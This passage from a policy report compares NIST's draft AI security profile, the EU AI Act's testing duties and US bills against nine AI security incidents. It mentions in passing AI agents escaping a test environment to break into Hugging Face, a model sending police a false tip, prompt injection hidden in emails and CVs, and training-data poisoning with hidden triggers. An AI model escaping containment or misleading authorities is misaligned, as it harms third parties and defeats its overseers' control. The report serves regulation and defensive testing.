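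For securing AI systems, the draft gives priority 1 to managing identities and credentials. It recommends giving AI systems their own identities and credentials so that staff can trace each action to the system that took it. Learning from security tests gets only priority 3, with the comment that standard practices apply. Megas and colleagues stress that 3 doesn't mean unimportant and that the rankings are subjective. Still, a company that works down the list would get to AI red teaming late, which seems a mistake because a test can show whether the higher-priority measures work.

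The Profile is still some way from finished. NIST published this preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST's control overlays are meant to be more specific. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By early December 2026, it had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive systems, but no public draft. It had not published an outline for the overlays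 that would cover the agents IBM tested.

Other US documents are more relevant to the events of 2026. In October, the NSA, NIST and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents (NSA, 2026). In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) notes that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. These were the conditions of OpenAI's July test. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks centred on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

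NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. It lists work still to be done, including collecting evidence and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a company that deploys the model and its users are all involved. The customers whose prompts leaked through a chain of providers had that problem.

### What the EU AI Act requires

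Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, judges creditworthiness or sets premiums for life and health insurance. The insurer's assistant for questions about leave probably isn't high-risk, but a model that its recruiters use to sort CVs would be. The law therefore covers the problem of an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV.

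Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour or output. The article names poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general wording covers it. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

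Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what attack success rate is too high.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer has to:

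- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce serious risks at EU level
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

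Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Since the dates have already moved once, companies planning around them should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

The maximum fine for breaking either article is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes

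€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For a small company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail missing from the Act. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The OWASP AI Exchange says its material shaped the draft security standard for the Act, so some of OWASP's voluntary advice may gain legal weight.

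### Does the Act cover research tests?

The first major use of these powers may concern security testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law's scope.

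They have a serious argument, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion would seem to cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up on real servers. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a closed test that went wrong, whereas the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. On that reading, the rules would apply to a planned real-world trial but not to a closed test that caused the same harm through poor isolation. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, but a court might well be reluctant to accept it.

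The exemption looks much weaker for models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been available for months when it sent police a false tip. Article 55 may not cover a model that small, though. The exemption also leaves other EU law in place, so it wouldn't protect a company from laws on hacking or data protection.

### Three proposals in Congress

No US federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published in Transformer in early December 2026, compared three major proposals that would change this to different degrees. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

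None of the following three AI proposals is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### The nine cases against the requirements

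In the table below, codes such as APP-02 refer to tests in OWASP's Testing Guide, and chapter numbers refer to OWASP's verification standard. Codes such as PR.AA-01 refer to outcomes in NIST's draft Profile, and article numbers refer to the EU AI Act.

| Case | Weakness | What addresses it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | Open database endpoint, editable system prompts | The older web standard (ASVS); chapters 3 and 5, on change control and access | The Testing Guide has a test for reading a system prompt but none named for rewriting one |
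| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden instructions in an email | APP-02, indirect prompt injection; DAT-02, data leaving during use | A pass covers only the attacks tried |
| IBM's two agent products | Poor isolation, broad permissions | APP-06, limits on agents; INF-03, plug-in boundaries; chapter 9 | No public draft of the overlays for agents |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | Stolen publishing credentials, versions not fixed | INF-01, supply chain tampering; ID.RA-09, authenticity of software | A malicious release can have a valid signature |
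| Corrupted training data | Hidden triggers and false facts | MOD-03 and INF-05, poisoning; Article 15 | A company that rents its model can't inspect the data or weights |
| Stolen keys and leaked prompts | Exposed keys, breached providers | PR.AA-01, credentials; requirement C9.4.3 | Customers can't inspect a provider's servers |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents left a test environment | The ten US practices; Article 55 | The practices are voluntary, and the Act may exempt research |
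| OpenAI's outages | Too little spare capacity, suppliers' faults | INF-02, resource exhaustion; GV.OC-05, knowing what the company depends on | INF-02 concerns overload, and Article 15's advice on backups covers only high-risk systems |
| Stalled robotaxis | Lost connections, a backlog of help requests | California's 30-second hotline rule; China's standard from July 2027 | Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, and no OWASP test is named for such a backlog |

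The guides touch on nearly every weakness, but the AI Act covers few of these cases, because an office assistant, a coding agent or a software library isn't normally a high-risk system. The break-in at Hugging Face is the only one of the nine cases with a clear link to the Act's duties for the most capable models, and lawyers dispute whether those duties apply.

Older EU laws require some testing that the AI Act does not. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where the risk warrants it. That would apply to employees' chats with an assistant. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most financial companies, including insurers, to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year. Regulators can order the larger ones to undergo a full red team exercise every three years.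 A European insurer may therefore already have to test its AI software, even if the AI Act does not require it.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Compulsory testing makes most sense when the harm falls on people who had no say. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the experts whose data leaked from Mercor couldn't inspect the software it used. The patient waiting for a delayed ambulance in San Francisco may never have used a robotaxi. A company that bears only part of the damage has too little reason to pay for tests, and competitors that skip them can release sooner. Buyers can't tell a tested assistant from an untested one in a demonstration. Private warnings don't always get a company to act quickly either, as Cline's response showed.

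Cost is a fair objection, especially for small companies. If checking each of the 191 requirements in OWASP's standard took half an hour, a full assessment would take

191 × 0.5 = 95.5 hours,

or about 12 working days, before anyone had repaired anything. McKinsey could easily afford that, but a start-up with five employees might not. Automated tests like CodeWall's lower the price, though a person still has to check the findings and fix the flaws. The better answer is to make the duty depend on the possible harm. An assistant that only answers questions about leave from a public handbook needs little more than the basic checks, whereas one that can send payments or direct traffic should have an outside test.

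Box-ticking is a harder problem. A company that has to produce a report may prefer testers who don't find much. Even tests done honestly can be misleading. Claude Code's Auto Mode had a perfect score, which would have satisfied most written rules, until a researcher designed an attack specifically for it.

The AI Act is open to the same problem, since developers set their own thresholds under Article 9. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring testers who are free to change their methods, publication of the number of attempts, and a list of what nobody tested. These requirements would make a poor test easier to recognise, though they would not guarantee a good one. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, welcomes the new standard as practical and testable. He works for a firm that sells such assessments, and firms like his would profit from a legal duty to test whether or not the tests were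 good.

Standards also age quickly. According to Respan, a software vendor, only two entries kept their places when OWASP revised its well-known list of the ten main risks for language models. The code LLM06 used to mean giving a model too much freedom to act and now means uncontrolled use of computing resources, so a contract that requires a supplier to "test for LLM06" could lead to the wrong test. Participants at NIST's January workshop brought up the stability of its Cyber AI Profile over time, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). The preliminary draft they discussed is older than the Hugging Face break-in, and NIST hasn't yet replaced it.

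Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't list them, so its wording won't go out of date. However, a developer can't be sure beforehand that its tests are good enough, and the Commission may have to argue the point in court. It seems better for the law to set the lasting duties, such as testing before release, reporting incidents and testing again after repairs, and for a regulator to name the technical standard and update it every year. OWASP recommends citing its requirements with a version number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, so that a contract or regulation keeps its meaning after the list changes.
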